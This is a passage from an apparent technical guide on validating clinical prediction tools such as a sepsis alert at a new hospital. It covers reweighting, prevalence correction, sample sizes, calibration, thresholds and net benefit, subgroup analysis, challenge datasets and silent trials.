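Using the standard error of the outside average in place of the spread between sites gives the outside evidence too much weight. Even when the average is known precisely, a particular hospital can be far from it. Suppose dozens of studies estimate the average AUROC at 0.80 with a standard error of 0.01. Putting 0.01 into the formula would produce a combined AUROC of 0.79 and give almost no weight to the hospital's own patients.

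The hospital should also check whether the two results are compatible before combining them. The gap between 0.80 and 0.70 is about one and a half times the gap typically expected from their uncertainties, so it could easily be due to chance. If the local result were 0.60, the gap would be about three times the expected size. The formula would still give 0.68, but before using it the hospital should look for a broken data feed or a group of patients that the outside studies didn't include.

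### Correcting for different patients

So far, we have treated the spread between sites as a single number. A hospital that knows why it differs from the sites already studied can sometimes do better by correcting for the difference. The corrections it can make depend on what stays the same across sites.

| What differs at the new site | What must stay the same | Local data needed | Correction |
|---|---|---|---|
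| Mix of patients (covariate shift) | The risk for patients with the same inputs | Inputs | Reweight the outside results |
| Prevalence only | How sick and healthy patients look to the model | Prevalence | Adjust the odds |
| What the inputs mean | Nothing that the model can rely on | Inputs and outcomes | None from outside data alone |

Settings can differ in their mix of patients. Suppose a vendor tested a tool on 1,000 people, 80% of them under 65. It was right for 90% of the younger patients and 70% of the older ones, or 86% overall. At the buyer's hospital, only 40% of patients are under 65. If the tool is as accurate for each age group there as it was in the vendor's test, it will be right for 78% of patients (0.4 × 90% + 0.6 × 70%). This calculation is equivalent to counting each of the vendor's younger patients as half a person and each older one as three people.

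Real patients differ in many ways at once, so there are too many groups to count by hand. *Transporting a prediction model for use in a new target population* (Steingrimsson, Gatsonis and Dahabreh, 2021) describes how to reweight instead. An analyst combines the outside and local records and fits a model that uses a patient's characteristics to estimate the probability that the record is local. The analyst then weights each outside patient by the estimated odds of being local, so that patients who resemble local ones count more, and recalculates the tool's error on the outside patients with these weights. The method needs no local outcomes, and it works even if the tool is a poor model.

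Weighting outside data to match a new site requires two conditions. Patients with the same recorded characteristics must have the same distribution of outcomes in both places, and every kind of patient at the new site must have some chance of appearing in the outside data. If the vendor tested the tool only on adults, weighting cannot show how well it works on children. *Transporting Predictions via Double Machine Learning* (2025) relies on the same two conditions to predict students' unknown outcomes, so they also apply outside medicine.

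Reweighting also makes the estimate less precise. In the age example, the 1,000 patients give about as much information as 500 would without weights, because the result depends heavily on the 200 older ones. *Generalized Prediction-Powered Inference, with Application to Binary Classifier Evaluation* (2026) describes a method that recovers some precision by using a second model's predictions of the missing local outcomes. The method compares these predictions between the local patients and the reweighted outside patients, then uses the difference to adjust the estimate.

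Van Leeuwen and colleagues say that real data commonly violate the first condition, for example because the sites differ in something the model doesn't record. For the 104 heart disease models that did worse in new data, they attribute about half of the fall in AUROC to a narrower mix of patients, while Van Calster and colleagues attribute about a third. On either estimate, a prediction that corrected only for patient mix would have underestimated the fall.

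### Correcting for prevalence

A pure change in prevalence is easier to handle. *Preventing dataset shift from breaking machine-learning biomarkers* (2021) points out that nobody has to build a new model, because Bayes' rule corrects the old one's probabilities:

New odds = old odds × (odds of the disease at the new site ÷ odds of the disease in the original data)

Suppose developers built a model in a setting where 10% of patients had the disease, and a hospital where 3% have it wants to use the model. The model estimates a patient's risk at 30%.

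1. The patient's odds are 0.30 ÷ 0.70, or 0.429.
2. The odds of the disease were 0.10 ÷ 0.90 = 0.111 in the original data and are 0.03 ÷ 0.97 = 0.031 at the hospital, a ratio of 0.278.
3. The new odds are 0.429 × 0.278, or 0.119.
4. Converting back, the risk is 0.119 ÷ 1.119, or about 11%.

A doctor who treats patients with a risk of 20% or more would treat this patient based on the uncorrected figure but not the corrected one. The correction multiplies every patient's odds by the same amount, so it doesn't change their ranking by risk or the AUROC. It also leaves the model's existing errors in place. *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* (2025) derives that an error in the log odds is the same size before and after the correction.

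The hospital needs only an estimate of its own prevalence. The workflow in *Deployment of Image Analysis Algorithms under Prevalence Shifts* (2023) requires no labelled local images and works on a model whose inner workings are secret. But the prevalence estimate must be accurate. If the true prevalence were 1.5%, the patient's risk would be about 5.5%, half the corrected figure. A hospital could easily make an error of that size for sepsis, because the prevalence depends on the definition used.

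### The same change can need opposite treatment

A lower prevalence does not always call for this correction. Suppose a model predicts heart attacks over the next ten years from age, blood pressure and diabetes, and a new clinic has a lower rate of heart attacks only because its patients are younger. A patient with a predicted risk of 30% still has a risk of 30%, because the other patients' ages do not change this patient's risk. Correcting the figure to 11% would seriously understate it.

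van Amsterdam (2024), in *A causal viewpoint on prediction model performance under changes in case-mix*, explains the difference by asking whether the model predicts from causes or from effects. Age and diabetes are causes of a heart attack. If a clinic has a different mix of them, a model that was well calibrated for every kind of patient stays calibrated, but its AUROC changes. A brain scan, by contrast, shows the effects of a stroke. If a specialist centre sees more strokes and they look the same on the scan, the AUROC stays the same while the calibration is lost.

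He tested part of this theory on 1,170 external validations of 342 cardiovascular models. As predicted, the relative change in AUROC varied about eight times as much for prognostic models as for diagnostic ones. But only 11 of the models were diagnostic, and the registry had no usable calibration data, so the support is fairly weak.

If a vendor reports that a tool's AUROC and calibration are both the same at ten hospitals, the theory implies that the hospitals probably have very similar patients. Evidence that one measure stayed the same while the other changed would be more reassuring, because it would show that the tool had been tested on different patient populations.

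Many tools use both causes and effects as inputs. The sepsis alert uses age and chronic illness, which are causes, and vital signs and lactate, which are effects. A change in patients could therefore affect both its AUROC and its calibration. If the inputs mean something different at a new site, neither carries over. For example, having a lactate result at all is a warning sign at a hospital where doctors order the test only when they suspect sepsis, but not at one that tests everybody on arrival. Reweighting will not reveal this without outcomes from the second hospital.

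### Drawing the differences between sites

A hospital therefore has to decide which of these situations it is in, and Pearl and Bareinboim (2014) argue in *External Validity* that it can't always do so from data alone. They call the problem transportability, and they study when researchers can apply a treatment effect measured in one population to another where nobody has run an experiment.

Their method uses a selection diagram. It is a drawing in which arrows run from causes to effects, with an extra square node for each place where two populations may differ. In their example, researchers run a trial in Los Angeles and want to know the treatment's effect in New York, where people are older. The diagram has four arrows:

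- from age to treatment, because older people seek treatment more often;
- from age to outcome;
- from treatment to outcome;
- from a square node to age, because the cities differ in age.

No square node points to the outcome, which means the researchers assume the treatment works equally well in both cities for people of the same age. If that is true, they can estimate the effect in New York by averaging the effects for each age group in Los Angeles, weighted by the share of New Yorkers in that group.

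Now suppose that the trial recorded language skills but not age, and that skills differ between the cities. The Los Angeles result needs adjustment if New Yorkers are older, but not if they are the same age and simply learn languages earlier. Both explanations can produce the same data, so someone has to know from another source which is true. Pearl and Bareinboim complain that researchers like to list threats to generalisation in public but keep their assumptions private, because stating them invites criticism.

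For the sepsis alert, a hospital would draw a square node on age, one on chronic illness and perhaps one on how often staff order lactate. It could correct for differences in age and chronic illness if it had data on them, but a difference in lactate ordering would be a reason to collect local outcomes. The diagram also helps with evidence of benefit. If a trial elsewhere showed that an alert saved lives, the effect would also depend on how quickly nurses could respond, so a hospital with fewer nurses at night should add a square node on response time.

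### Should local validation replace external validation?

*All models are local* (Youssef, Pencina and colleagues, 2023) proposes replacing external validation with recurring local validation. Each site would first validate the tool on its historical records, then run it silently and use the results to tune it.

They give several reasons. Researchers usually choose external datasets for their availability, not for how well they represent the places where people will use the tool. Vendors sell the same product in many countries and can't test it on every population before selling it. Many tools depend on how a hospital operates as well as on biology. If a model that predicts readmission worked equally well in Palo Alto, Durham and Mumbai, they say, that result would need explaining.

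They also reject the idea that a hospital can skip local testing because a tool did well at a similar one. There is no validated measure of how similar two populations are, and even hospitals with similar patients may have different equipment and routines. This is a strong objection to borrowing evidence just because another hospital seems similar. It is weaker where a hospital can state what differs and correct for it.

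But Youssef and colleagues go further and suggest that external validation may not even be necessary. There are three good reasons to keep it.

Small sites have too few cases to measure a tool's performance precisely. If a clinic sees ten septic patients in a year and its tool catches six, the measured sensitivity is 60%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 26% to 88%, which is too wide to distinguish a poor tool from a good one. The clinic can either rely largely on evidence from elsewhere or wait years to collect enough of its own, and the tool and the clinic's patients will change in that time.

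Even a large site may not detect rare harms from its own data. Suppose a tool causes a serious injury once in every 10,000 uses. A hospital that uses it 2,000 times a year has an 82% chance of seeing no injuries that year, in which case its own data would give it no reason to worry. Forty such hospitals would expect about eight injuries a year between them, and pooling their reports could reveal a pattern.

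External validation screens out bad tools before anyone spends money on a local trial. Collins and colleagues cite the Framingham score, which British guidelines once recommended for predicting heart disease. An external test found that its predicted risks were systematically wrong and that it had no net benefit at the treatment thresholds then in use. Every practice in the country could learn from that one study to be cautious, whereas with only local validation each would have had to discover the problem separately.

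Multi-site studies also show what makes a tool's performance change, which a single site cannot learn alone. *From bedside to bench* calls external validation essential for any tool intended for use beyond its original setting, partly because such validation shows how stable the relation between inputs and outcomes is. Like Youssef and colleagues, the paper holds that no tool is ever fully validated and that testing has to continue.

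Collins and colleagues criticise journals that refuse to publish a new model without an external validation, because this encourages researchers to test the model on whatever small dataset they can find. They think a model may not need external validation immediately if its developers used a large dataset that represents the intended patients.

It is better to use outside evidence to choose which tool to try and local evidence to decide whether to switch it on. Where a site has plenty of cases, its own results should count for more than outside evidence, as the combining formula implies. Outside evidence still has to count for more when harms are rare or sites are small.

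### How employment testing came to accept borrowed evidence

Psychologists who study hiring tests long believed that each employer needed to validate a test on its own staff, but they moved away from this view half a century ago. A test could predict job performance well at one firm and hardly at all at another with similar jobs, so they had assumed that validity depended on unknown details of the workplace. They called this situational specificity.

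Frank Schmidt and John Hunter challenged the belief that a test's validity differs widely between workplaces in *Development of a General Solution to the Problem of Validity Generalization* (1977). Most local studies were small, and small studies give scattered results even when nothing differs between firms. Suppose a test has a true correlation of 0.25 with job performance everywhere. In studies of 70 employees, the measured correlation would usually fall between 0.03 and 0.47, so firms could reach opposite conclusions about the same test. Schmidt and Hunter subtracted the variation they expected from sampling error and other flaws in the studies, and much of the apparent difference between workplaces disappeared. Employers could then rely on pooled results, an approach called validity generalisation.

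Pooled results can be wrong too. Researchers have both test scores and job performance only for people who were hired, which tends to weaken the correlation between the two, so they adjust it upwards. Sackett, Zhang, Berry and Lievens (2022), in *Revisiting Meta-Analytic Estimates of Validity in Personnel Selection*, argued that earlier researchers had often adjusted too much. They estimated a correlation of 0.31 for tests of cognitive ability, compared with a widely cited earlier figure of 0.51. If they are right, every employer that relied on the earlier figure overestimated how well these tests predict job performance.

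The psychologists' conclusion doesn't apply to the medical tools described above. Their studies had dozens of people, so chance could explain much of the variation in results. Studies of Epic's tools often have tens of thousands, so chance explains almost none of the variation among them, and the 0.05 spread that van Leeuwen and colleagues found already excludes sampling error. Each hospital also produces the sepsis alert's inputs in its own way, whereas applicants at every firm answer the same test questions. AI hiring tools that score CVs or video interviews may have more in common with the sepsis alert than with a written test.

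US regulators have written down when an employer may borrow a study. The Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which four federal agencies adopted in 1978, apply when a hiring test rejects a disproportionate share of people of one race, sex or ethnic group. An employer may then defend the test with someone else's validity study if:

- the study clearly shows that the test is valid;
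- an analysis of both jobs shows that people in them do substantially the same main tasks;
- the study examined whether the test is fair to the groups that make up a significant part of the employer's labour market.

If no fairness study exists and the employer can't feasibly do one, it may temporarily use the borrowed evidence unless something else differs that is likely to affect validity significantly. The Guidelines also rule out a test's reputation, sales literature or popularity as evidence. A hospital could adopt nearly all of these rules by replacing "main tasks" with "clinical decision."

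The Guidelines' legal position has become less secure. They are agency guidance, not a statute, and they rest on the doctrine of disparate impact, under which a neutral practice can be unlawful because of its effects. In April 2025, the president ordered federal agencies to give low priority to enforcing that doctrine. The order didn't repeal the Guidelines, and it couldn't change the Civil Rights Act, which has expressly covered disparate impact in employment since 1991 and allows applicants to sue. Before relying on the Guidelines' wording, an employer should check whether the agencies have since withdrawn or rewritten them.

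### Deciding whether two sites are comparable

Since nobody has a validated score for similarity, a buyer has to compare sites point by point. *A roadmap to fair and trustworthy prediction model validation in healthcare* (2023) asks for a representative sample of the target population, the same input variables and the same definition of the outcome. Together with the conditions for reweighting and the employment rules, that suggests the following checks on an outside study:

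1. It tested the same version of the tool with the same settings. All four health systems in Wong's study had localised the Epic model, so their results are weak evidence for a hospital that won't.
2. Staff used the tool for the same decision at the same point in care. An AUROC from an emergency department is a poor guide to the wards.
3. Every sizeable group of local patients appears in the study. If only the proportions differ, the buyer can reweight the results, but if a group is missing it needs its own data.
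4. The study reports prevalence, and the buyer knows its own. If nothing else differs, it can adjust the risks and recalculate the PPV.
5. The inputs come from similar equipment, and staff record them as often and for the same reasons. If not, the buyer needs local outcomes.
6. The researchers defined and looked for the outcome in the way that the buyer would. Otherwise the two sets of figures may not be comparable at all.
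7. Usual care is similar, including how early staff begin treatment without the tool.
8. The data are recent enough to reflect current practice at both sites.
9. For any claim that the tool improves outcomes, the buyer has as many people free to respond to an alert as the study site had.

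## What must a validation study at the site of use contain?

A local study usually starts by running the tool on past patients whose outcomes the hospital knows and checking how often the output was right. Most misleading results come from earlier choices about which patients to include, which data the tool gets and what counts as a correct answer. The hospital should therefore write down these choices, and the results it would accept, before anyone runs the tool.

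The size of the study can depend on the risk. Helsedirektoratet accepts a limited study if a hospital with similar patients, identical equipment and comparable protocols has already validated the tool, and expects a more thorough one if the tool will be highly autonomous. Norwegian hospitals also need a legal basis for using patient records in the study, and a data processing agreement if the supplier will handle those records.

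### Setting up the study

The protocol should first state the decision the tool will inform and who makes it. For the sepsis alert, it might require the ward nurse to examine a patient within half an hour of the score reaching the threshold, and to call a doctor if infection seems likely. This settles later questions, such as how many false alarms are acceptable and how far ahead the alert should predict. More false alarms are acceptable if an alert leads to a quick examination than if it leads to a course of antibiotics, and a nurse who has to act within half an hour has little use for a warning about something three days away.

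The study should include every patient on whom the tool would have run during a recent period. Riley, Archer and colleagues warn in *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 2)* (2024) that convenient datasets often cover a narrower group. UK Biobank, for example, contains only people who joined between the ages of 40 and 69, so it can't show how a model performs in anyone younger or older. The study should also include patients without a usable score, and count those who had sepsis as misses. If the vendor has localised the tool using the hospital's own records, the hospital has to test it on other patients, preferably later ones.

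Staff then have to check that each data field matches the definition the tool uses. Even correct values can have the wrong time attached. A lactate result is timed when the nurse draws the blood and again when the laboratory reports it, and a live tool can use the result only after the second time. If the study uses the first, the tool gets the result early and seems to give more warning than it would on the ward. Riley and colleagues say that most models come without instructions for handling missing values, so the hospital should find out what the live software does when a result is missing and do the same in the study. It is also worth checking the tool's inputs by hand against the charts of a few dozen patients.

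The reference standard is hard to get right. Riley and colleagues recommend defining the outcome the same way for everyone, judging it without knowledge of the model's inputs, and excluding those inputs from the definition. Sepsis studies can hardly avoid breaking the last rule, because sepsis models and the usual definitions of sepsis both rely on vital signs and laboratory results.

Wong and colleagues acknowledge another problem with their automated version of Sepsis-3, which agrees only imperfectly with doctors who read the charts. Because the definition requires cultures and antibiotics, a case that both the doctors and the alert missed counts as a correct non-alert, which inflates the measured sensitivity. To find such cases, clinicians have to read the charts of patients who had no alert, which is slow. In Tuttle and colleagues' data, 1.5% of the stays without an alert involved sepsis,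 so reading 200 of those charts would turn up about three cases. Reading only the charts with alerts is quicker, but it measures PPV and not sensitivity.

### Acceptance criteria and the number of patients

If a hospital doesn't set its acceptance criteria before it sees the results, it may well decide that 65% sensitivity is acceptable because it has already spent a year buying the tool. For the sepsis alert, the criteria might be a confidence interval for sensitivity that lies entirely above 70%, no more alerts than nurses can answer, and better performance than current practice.

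The width of that confidence interval depends mainly on the number of patients who had sepsis. Whittle, Ensor and colleagues (2025), in *Extended sample size calculations for evaluation of prediction models using a threshold*, suggest aiming for an interval no more than 10 percentage points wide, which means a margin of 5 points either way. Their formula for sensitivity amounts to:

True cases needed = sensitivity × (1 − sensitivity) ÷ (margin ÷ 1.96)²

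If the hospital expects a sensitivity of about 80%, it needs 0.80 × 0.20 ÷ (0.05 ÷ 1.96)², or 246 patients with sepsis. If 3% of its patients have sepsis, it has to include 246 ÷ 0.03, or about 8,200 patients. At a prevalence of 2%, it would need 12,300.

| Patients with sepsis | Margin around a sensitivity of 80% | All patients, if 3% have sepsis |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | ±16 points | 830 |
| 50 | ±11 points | 1,700 |
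| 100 | ±8 points | 3,300 |
| 246 | ±5 points | 8,200 |
| 1,000 | ±2.5 points | 33,000 |

Halving the margin of error takes four times as many cases. Specificity is much easier to estimate precisely because nearly everyone in the study is a non-case. The same 8,200 patients would be enough to estimate it to within 1 percentage point.

Measuring calibration can require more cases than any of this. A common rule of thumb is to include 100 or 200 patients with the outcome, but Riley, Snell and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 3)*, show how unreliable a small study can be. They simulated 100 validation studies of a model that predicts whether patients in hospital with COVID-19 will deteriorate. Each study had 100 patients, about 43 of whom deteriorated, and the model was perfectly calibrated in the simulation. Yet among patients with a predicted risk below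 5%, the estimated true risk ranged from about zero to 30% across the studies. They calculated that a study would need 949 patients, 408 of them with the outcome, to measure this model's calibration well, but only 347 patients to measure AUROC alone. If 5% of records are likely to be incomplete, the study would need 999 patients instead of 949.

A hospital that only wants to know whether a tool performs above a minimum level can sometimes use fewer cases. *The Challenge Dataset* (Sanayei, Abdalla and colleagues, 2022) tabulates how many are needed. If the true sensitivity is 80%, a study with 130 cases has an 80% chance of showing that it is above 70%. For the same chance of showing that it is above 75%, the study needs 463 cases, so the hospital should consider how strict a minimum it needs.

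### What a small site can do

Before starting a validation study, a small hospital should work out how precisely it can estimate the system's performance from its records. Riley and colleagues recommend calculating the expected width of the confidence interval when the size of the dataset is fixed. If the records contain 50 patients with sepsis, the hospital can estimate sensitivity to within about 11 percentage points, and it can decide whether that precision is worth the effort.

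A hospital can get more sepsis cases by going further back, although older records may reflect different care, or by pooling data with neighbouring hospitals that use the same version and settings. It can also save work by including every septic patient from several years but only a random sample of the others. With 246 septic patients and 500 others, it would have to prepare 746 records instead of 8,200. It can then estimate sensitivity from the septic patients and specificity from the others. It has to calculate the PPV from these two estimates and the hospital's real prevalence, because a third of this sample has sepsis.

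A small study can answer some questions. Whittle and colleagues' formulas show that about 150 alerts are enough to estimate a PPV near 11% to within 5 percentage points. A small study can also expose a serious failure. If a tool caught 80% of septic patients, it would have less than a one in 1,000 chance of catching four or fewer out of 12. A clinic with that result should suspect the data feed or the tool, however good the published studies are.

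Measuring a tool's performance precisely is also a different aim from deciding whether to use it. In *Bayesian Sample Size Calculations for External Validation Studies of Risk Prediction Models*, Sadatsafavi, Gustafson and colleagues (2026) use findings from earlier studies to estimate how much a new study of a given size would improve that decision. For the COVID-19 model, this approach required considerably fewer patients than measuring calibration precisely.

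Hospitals without data scientists can still run a useful local check. Awais and Rehman (2026), in *From plug-and-play to institution-calibrated radiology AI*, suggest that a radiology department collect a representative set of its own images, compare the tool's output with its radiologists' readings or another accepted standard, and examine the results for each main scanner, protocol and care setting. A radiologist in *Radiology Staff Experiences With Integrating Artificial Intelligence Into Radiology Practice*, a case study of a Swedish hospital, described checking between a hundred and a thousand local cases before the hospital introduced its system. Software may make such checks easier. *FAIVOR*, by Slob, Akhmad and colleagues, describes a program that fetches a model and tests it inside the hospital, so patient data don't have to leave. The program is still in development and can't yet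 handle images.

### Ranking and calibration

Van Calster and colleagues recommend that every validation study report the AUROC, a calibration plot, net benefit, and a plot of predicted risks for patients with and without the outcome. Researchers often leave out calibration. *Before Sepsis Strikes* (2026), a review of models that predict sepsis after abdominal surgery, found an explicit calibration analysis in only nine of 45 studies.

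A single calibration figure can be misleading. Riley and colleagues tested a model that predicts death within 30 days of a heart attack on 38,642 patients. The number of deaths was within about 1% of the number predicted, but the model greatly overestimated the risk of the sickest patients. A common plot that sorts patients into ten equal groups by predicted risk would have hidden most of this error, because nine of the groups had predicted risks below 20%. Riley and colleagues recommend fitting a smooth curve to the individual patients' data instead.

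They also think the error might not matter much. Doctors would probably treat a patient with a 40% risk of dying much like one with a 60% risk, and the model was well calibrated between 5% and 10%, where a treatment decision is more likely to change. A hospital should therefore look most closely at calibration near its own treatment threshold. If the tool's score isn't a probability, as with the Epic Sepsis Model, staff can still plot what share of local patients at each score had sepsis, to learn what risk a score of 30 represents there.

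### Choosing a threshold

The table shows how three thresholds might perform at a hospital with 10,000 stays a year, 300 of which involve sepsis. It counts each patient once.

| | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 80% | 60% | 40% |
| Specificity | 82% | 92% | 97% |
| Septic patients found | 240 | 180 | 120 |
| False alarms | 1,746 | 776 | 291 |
| Alerts per day | 5.4 | 2.6 | 1.1 |
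| Net benefit if 19 false alarms per case are acceptable | **148** | 139 | 105 |
| Net benefit if 9 are acceptable | 46 | **94** | 88 |
| Net benefit if 4 are acceptable | −197 | −14 | **47** |

The number of alerts per day shows whether staff can cope, but not whether the extra cases are worth the extra work. Net benefit puts the two on one scale. Sadatsafavi and colleagues give a formula equivalent to this one:

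Net benefit = sensitivity × prevalence − (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence) × w

The weight w is the harm of one false alarm as a fraction of the benefit of one correct alert. If clinicians would accept up to nine false alarms to find one septic patient, w is 1/9. For the middle threshold, the net benefit is 0.60 × 0.03 − 0.08 × 0.97 × 1/9, or 0.0094. Over 10,000 stays, that is equivalent to finding 94 septic patients with no false alarms.

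The best threshold depends on w. Clinicians who would accept 19 false alarms per case should choose the low threshold, and those who would accept only four should choose the high one. The hospital should also compare the tool with having no alert, which has a net benefit of zero. If clinicians would accept only four false alarms per case, the low and middle thresholds have a negative net benefit, so having no alert would be better. In every row of the table, examining all 10,000 patients would be far worse than using the tool.

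Riley and colleagues advise settling the acceptable trade-off with clinicians and patients before the analysis, and using a range of trade-offs because people will disagree. The trade-off determines the threshold directly when a tool gives well-calibrated probabilities, as it does for ADNEX. If the tool gives a score that isn't a probability, the hospital has to compare several thresholds, as in the table.

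Two popular shortcuts for choosing a threshold ignore harm. Some analysts choose the threshold with the highest sum of sensitivity and specificity. In the table, this is always the low threshold, regardless of how the nurses view false alarms. Van Calster and colleagues point out that this rule implicitly sets the threshold at the prevalence, which at 3% would mean accepting about 32 false alarms per case. Other analysts require a fixed sensitivity, such as 90%, but the number of false alarms needed to reach it can differ greatly between hospitals. Fixing the sensitivity makes sense for comparing sites, as Wong and colleagues did, but not for running an alert on a ward.

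Workload can still rule out a threshold with high net benefit. If the nurses have time for only two extra examinations a day, the middle threshold won't work, because some of its 2.6 daily alerts will go unanswered.

### Counting patients or counting predictions

The Epic Sepsis Model calculates a new score every 15 minutes, so one patient can have hundreds. A study can measure whether the model ever flagged a patient before sepsis began, or whether sepsis followed soon after each score, and the two methods can give very different results.

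A hypothetical patient, scored every 15 minutes, develops sepsis 40 hours after arriving. The score is above the threshold from hour 10 to hour 15 and again from hour 38. A study that counts patients records one success. If the study instead counts every score, and treats a high one as correct only if sepsis begins within four hours, it records 20 false alarms between hours 10 and 15, eight misses between hours 36 and 38, and eight correct high scores between hours 38 and 40. For this patient, PPV is 8 out of 28 and sensitivity is 8 out of 16.

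Wong and colleagues did both calculations at the same thresholds.

| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPV, counting patients | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| PPV, counting predictions, sepsis within 4 hours | 2% | 2% | 4% | 2% |
| Sensitivity, counting predictions, within 4 hours | 25% | 42% | 44% | 37% |
| High scores to evaluate per true case, within 4 hours | 69 | 60 | 24 | 43 |
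| Same, within 12 hours | 35 | 26 | 22 | 21 |
| Same, at any time in the stay | 8 | 4 | 7 | 4 |

The number of high scores per true case depends heavily on the time window. A team that keeps a daily list of patients to watch might accept four to eight. For a nurse who has to respond at once, the relevant figure is closer to 24 to 69.

Tuttle and colleagues compared the two methods on 31,951 hospital stays. The analysis by patient gave an AUROC of 0.86 and six false alerts for each correct one. In the other analysis, every hour they took the highest score from the past two hours and checked whether sepsis began in the next eight. The AUROC fell to 0.62, with 24 false alerts for each correct one.

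They argue that counting patients is biased in the model's favour. For patients with sepsis, they had used the highest score from the eight hours before it began, which excluded earlier false alarms. For everyone else, they had used the highest score from the whole stay. Those stays had a median length of 4.7 hours, compared with 6.8 days for patients with sepsis, so most left little time for a false alarm.

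This criticism is convincing, but 0.62 isn't the model's definitive AUROC either. At Wong's four sites, the AUROC for predictions within four hours was 0.75 to 0.86. Some of the gap may be because those sites had localised the model, and because Tuttle and colleagues calculated performance separately for each hour of the stay before averaging it.

The 69 high scores would usually produce fewer than 69 interruptions, because many come from the same patient a few minutes apart and hospitals usually silence repeat alerts. In Wong and colleagues' simulation, silencing a patient's alerts for eight hours after each one greatly reduced the number of alerts, but most of those that remained were still false. Silencing can also hide correct alerts. When Tuttle and colleagues added an eight-hour silence, the AUROC fell to 0.53, little better than chance, probably because early false alarms silenced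 later, correct ones.

The best approach is for a hospital to run its old records through the exact alert rule it plans to use, including any silencing, and count the alerts that would have sounded on each shift. It can then report how many septic patients would have set off a timely alert and how many alerts nurses would have had to answer for each such patient.

### Why subgroup results rarely reassure

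A tool can work badly for one group of patients even when its overall result is good. In Tuttle and colleagues' study, the AUROC was 0.86 for all patients but 0.75 for those over 69, who had more than half of the sepsis cases. Among patients without sepsis, the alert flagged 32% of those over 69 and 1% of those under 34. On a ward that mostly treats older people, the tool would perform much worse than it did overall.

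That difference was easy to detect because the oldest group had 550 cases. Most subgroups are far smaller. The model caught 63% of septic white patients and 60% of septic Black patients, and the study reported similar performance across racial groups. But only 77 of the Black patients had sepsis. The 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from about 15 points worse for Black patients to 8 points better, so the study couldn't rule out a serious gap.

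Estimating a sensitivity near 60% to within 5 points takes about 370 cases. These hospitals recorded 77 cases among Black patients in two and a half months, so they would need about a year of data for that group alone. Some groups are too small to provide enough cases in a practical amount of time. Wong and colleagues found no major sign of unequal performance by age, sex, race or ethnicity after accounting for sepsis rates, but MetroHealth had only 30 septic Asian patients in more than a year, which gives a sensitivity estimate a margin of error of about 18 points.

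The hospital would do better to decide in advance how large a gap would be unacceptable, then report whether the study could have detected it. If it couldn't, the result for that group is unknown. The hospital can keep collecting cases after the tool goes live or pool its cases with those from other sites. It should also avoid testing dozens of subgroups and reacting to whichever looks worst. With 20 independent comparisons at the 5% significance level, there is a 64% chance that at least one will look significant when no real difference exists.

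Where the tool clearly performs badly for a group, Helsedirektoratet requires a plan to give those patients appropriate care.

### A challenge dataset for imaging

Rare findings raise the same problem of small numbers. A random sample of chest X-rays may contain no cases of pneumomediastinum (air trapped in the middle of the chest), which can be a surgical emergency. Sanayei and colleagues address this by deliberately adding difficult images.

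Researchers tested a commercial tool at Trillium Health Partners, a hospital group near Toronto. The tool marks chest X-rays as normal or abnormal so that radiologists can read the abnormal ones first. The researchers used the 250 most recent suitable X-rays and 160 others chosen because they were of poor quality or showed critical, unusual or solitary findings. A patient with a collapsed lung often has a chest tube, so a model may learn to recognise the tube instead of the collapse. To test for this shortcut, the researchers included 20 collapsed lungs with tubes and 20 without among the 160.

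The team set a minimum for each category in advance. The lower confidence limit had to be above 85% for ordinary images and above 80% for critical findings, but only above 60% for poor-quality images, which human readers also find difficult.

The developer had reported a sensitivity of 95.9% and a specificity of 93.4%, but on the 250 ordinary images the tool's sensitivity was 75.2% and its specificity was 82.9%. Even the upper limit of the confidence interval for sensitivity, 82.4%, was below the minimum. The tool detected only about half of the images with critical, unusual or solitary findings. A radiologist then reviewed individual errors and found that the tool had missed an obvious pneumomediastinum, as had three other models the team had trained on public data.

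The difficult categories are useful for finding failures but not for measuring how often they occur. If the tool misses half of 20 images, its true sensitivity could be anywhere from about 27% to 73%. Almost all the difficult images were abnormal, so they couldn't show how often unusual but healthy chests cause false alarms. Because the team chose the images, the results can't be used to predict how many errors the tool would make in a normal week.

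Sanayei and colleagues estimate that radiologists could collect over 80% of the set within six months of routine work, though a few of the rarer images needed three years of records. The hospital takes about 40,000 chest X-rays a year, so the set is about 1% of its yearly volume, and they suggest 1% as a rule of thumb. But the number of images needed depends on the precision the hospital wants, not on its volume. A clinic that takes 4,000 X-rays a year would still need about 400 images, or 10% of its volume, for an equally precise test.

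### Accept, localise, restrict or reject

If the tool meets every criterion, the hospital can accept it for a silent trial. If a confidence interval includes both acceptable and unacceptable values, the tool hasn't passed yet, and the hospital needs more cases or a stronger reason to rely on outside evidence.

A tool that ranks patients well but produces too many alerts or consistently overestimates risk may need only localisation. Awais and Rehman warn that hospitals can't make every change themselves. Whether a hospital may move a threshold depends on the product's specifications and the hospital's own rules, while retraining the model will almost always require the vendor and a regulatory review. After any such change, staff should test the tool on patients whose data they didn't use to make the change, because even a threshold can be overfitted.

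Restricting where a system is used makes sense when its failures have a clear boundary. If a sepsis alert works in the emergency department but not on the wards, the hospital can run it only in the emergency department. Sanayei and colleagues suggest switching an X-ray tool off for intensive care and other inpatients if chest tubes cause it to make errors. The software must be able to enforce the limit, because busy staff can't be expected to remember which results to ignore.

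The hospital should reject a tool that ranks patients no better than current practice, or whose alerts mostly come after treatment has begun, because moving the threshold won't fix either problem.

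## How is a tool tested in live use before people rely on it?

A tool that performs well on old records can still fail on a ward. Old records are complete, but a live tool has to work with the data that has arrived so far. A lactate result may come an hour late, nurses may enter vital signs in a batch at the end of a round, and the live interface may deliver data in a different format from the archive. Testing on old records also can't show how people will respond to an alert.

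Hospitals can look for the data problems with a silent trial, which runs the tool on current patients without showing its output. They can then study how people respond to the tool in limited use, when one ward or clinic starts acting on the output.

### A failure that only live data revealed

In *The silent trial*, Kwong, Erdman and colleagues (2022) describe a model that predicts from ultrasound images which infants with a swollen kidney will need surgery. On held-back data from the Toronto children's hospital where they built it, the model had an AUROC of 0.90. When they ran it silently on new patients there in late 2020, the AUROC was 0.50, and it flagged every kidney.

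The main cause of the lower AUROC was the file format. The original images were JPEGs and the new ones were PNGs, and when the team converted the new images to JPEGs, the AUROC rose to 0.84. The team had first suspected a change in the patients, who were younger than before and more often had the obstruction on the right side, but adding age and side to the model barely helped. A test on the hospital's old JPEGs could not have revealed the format problem.

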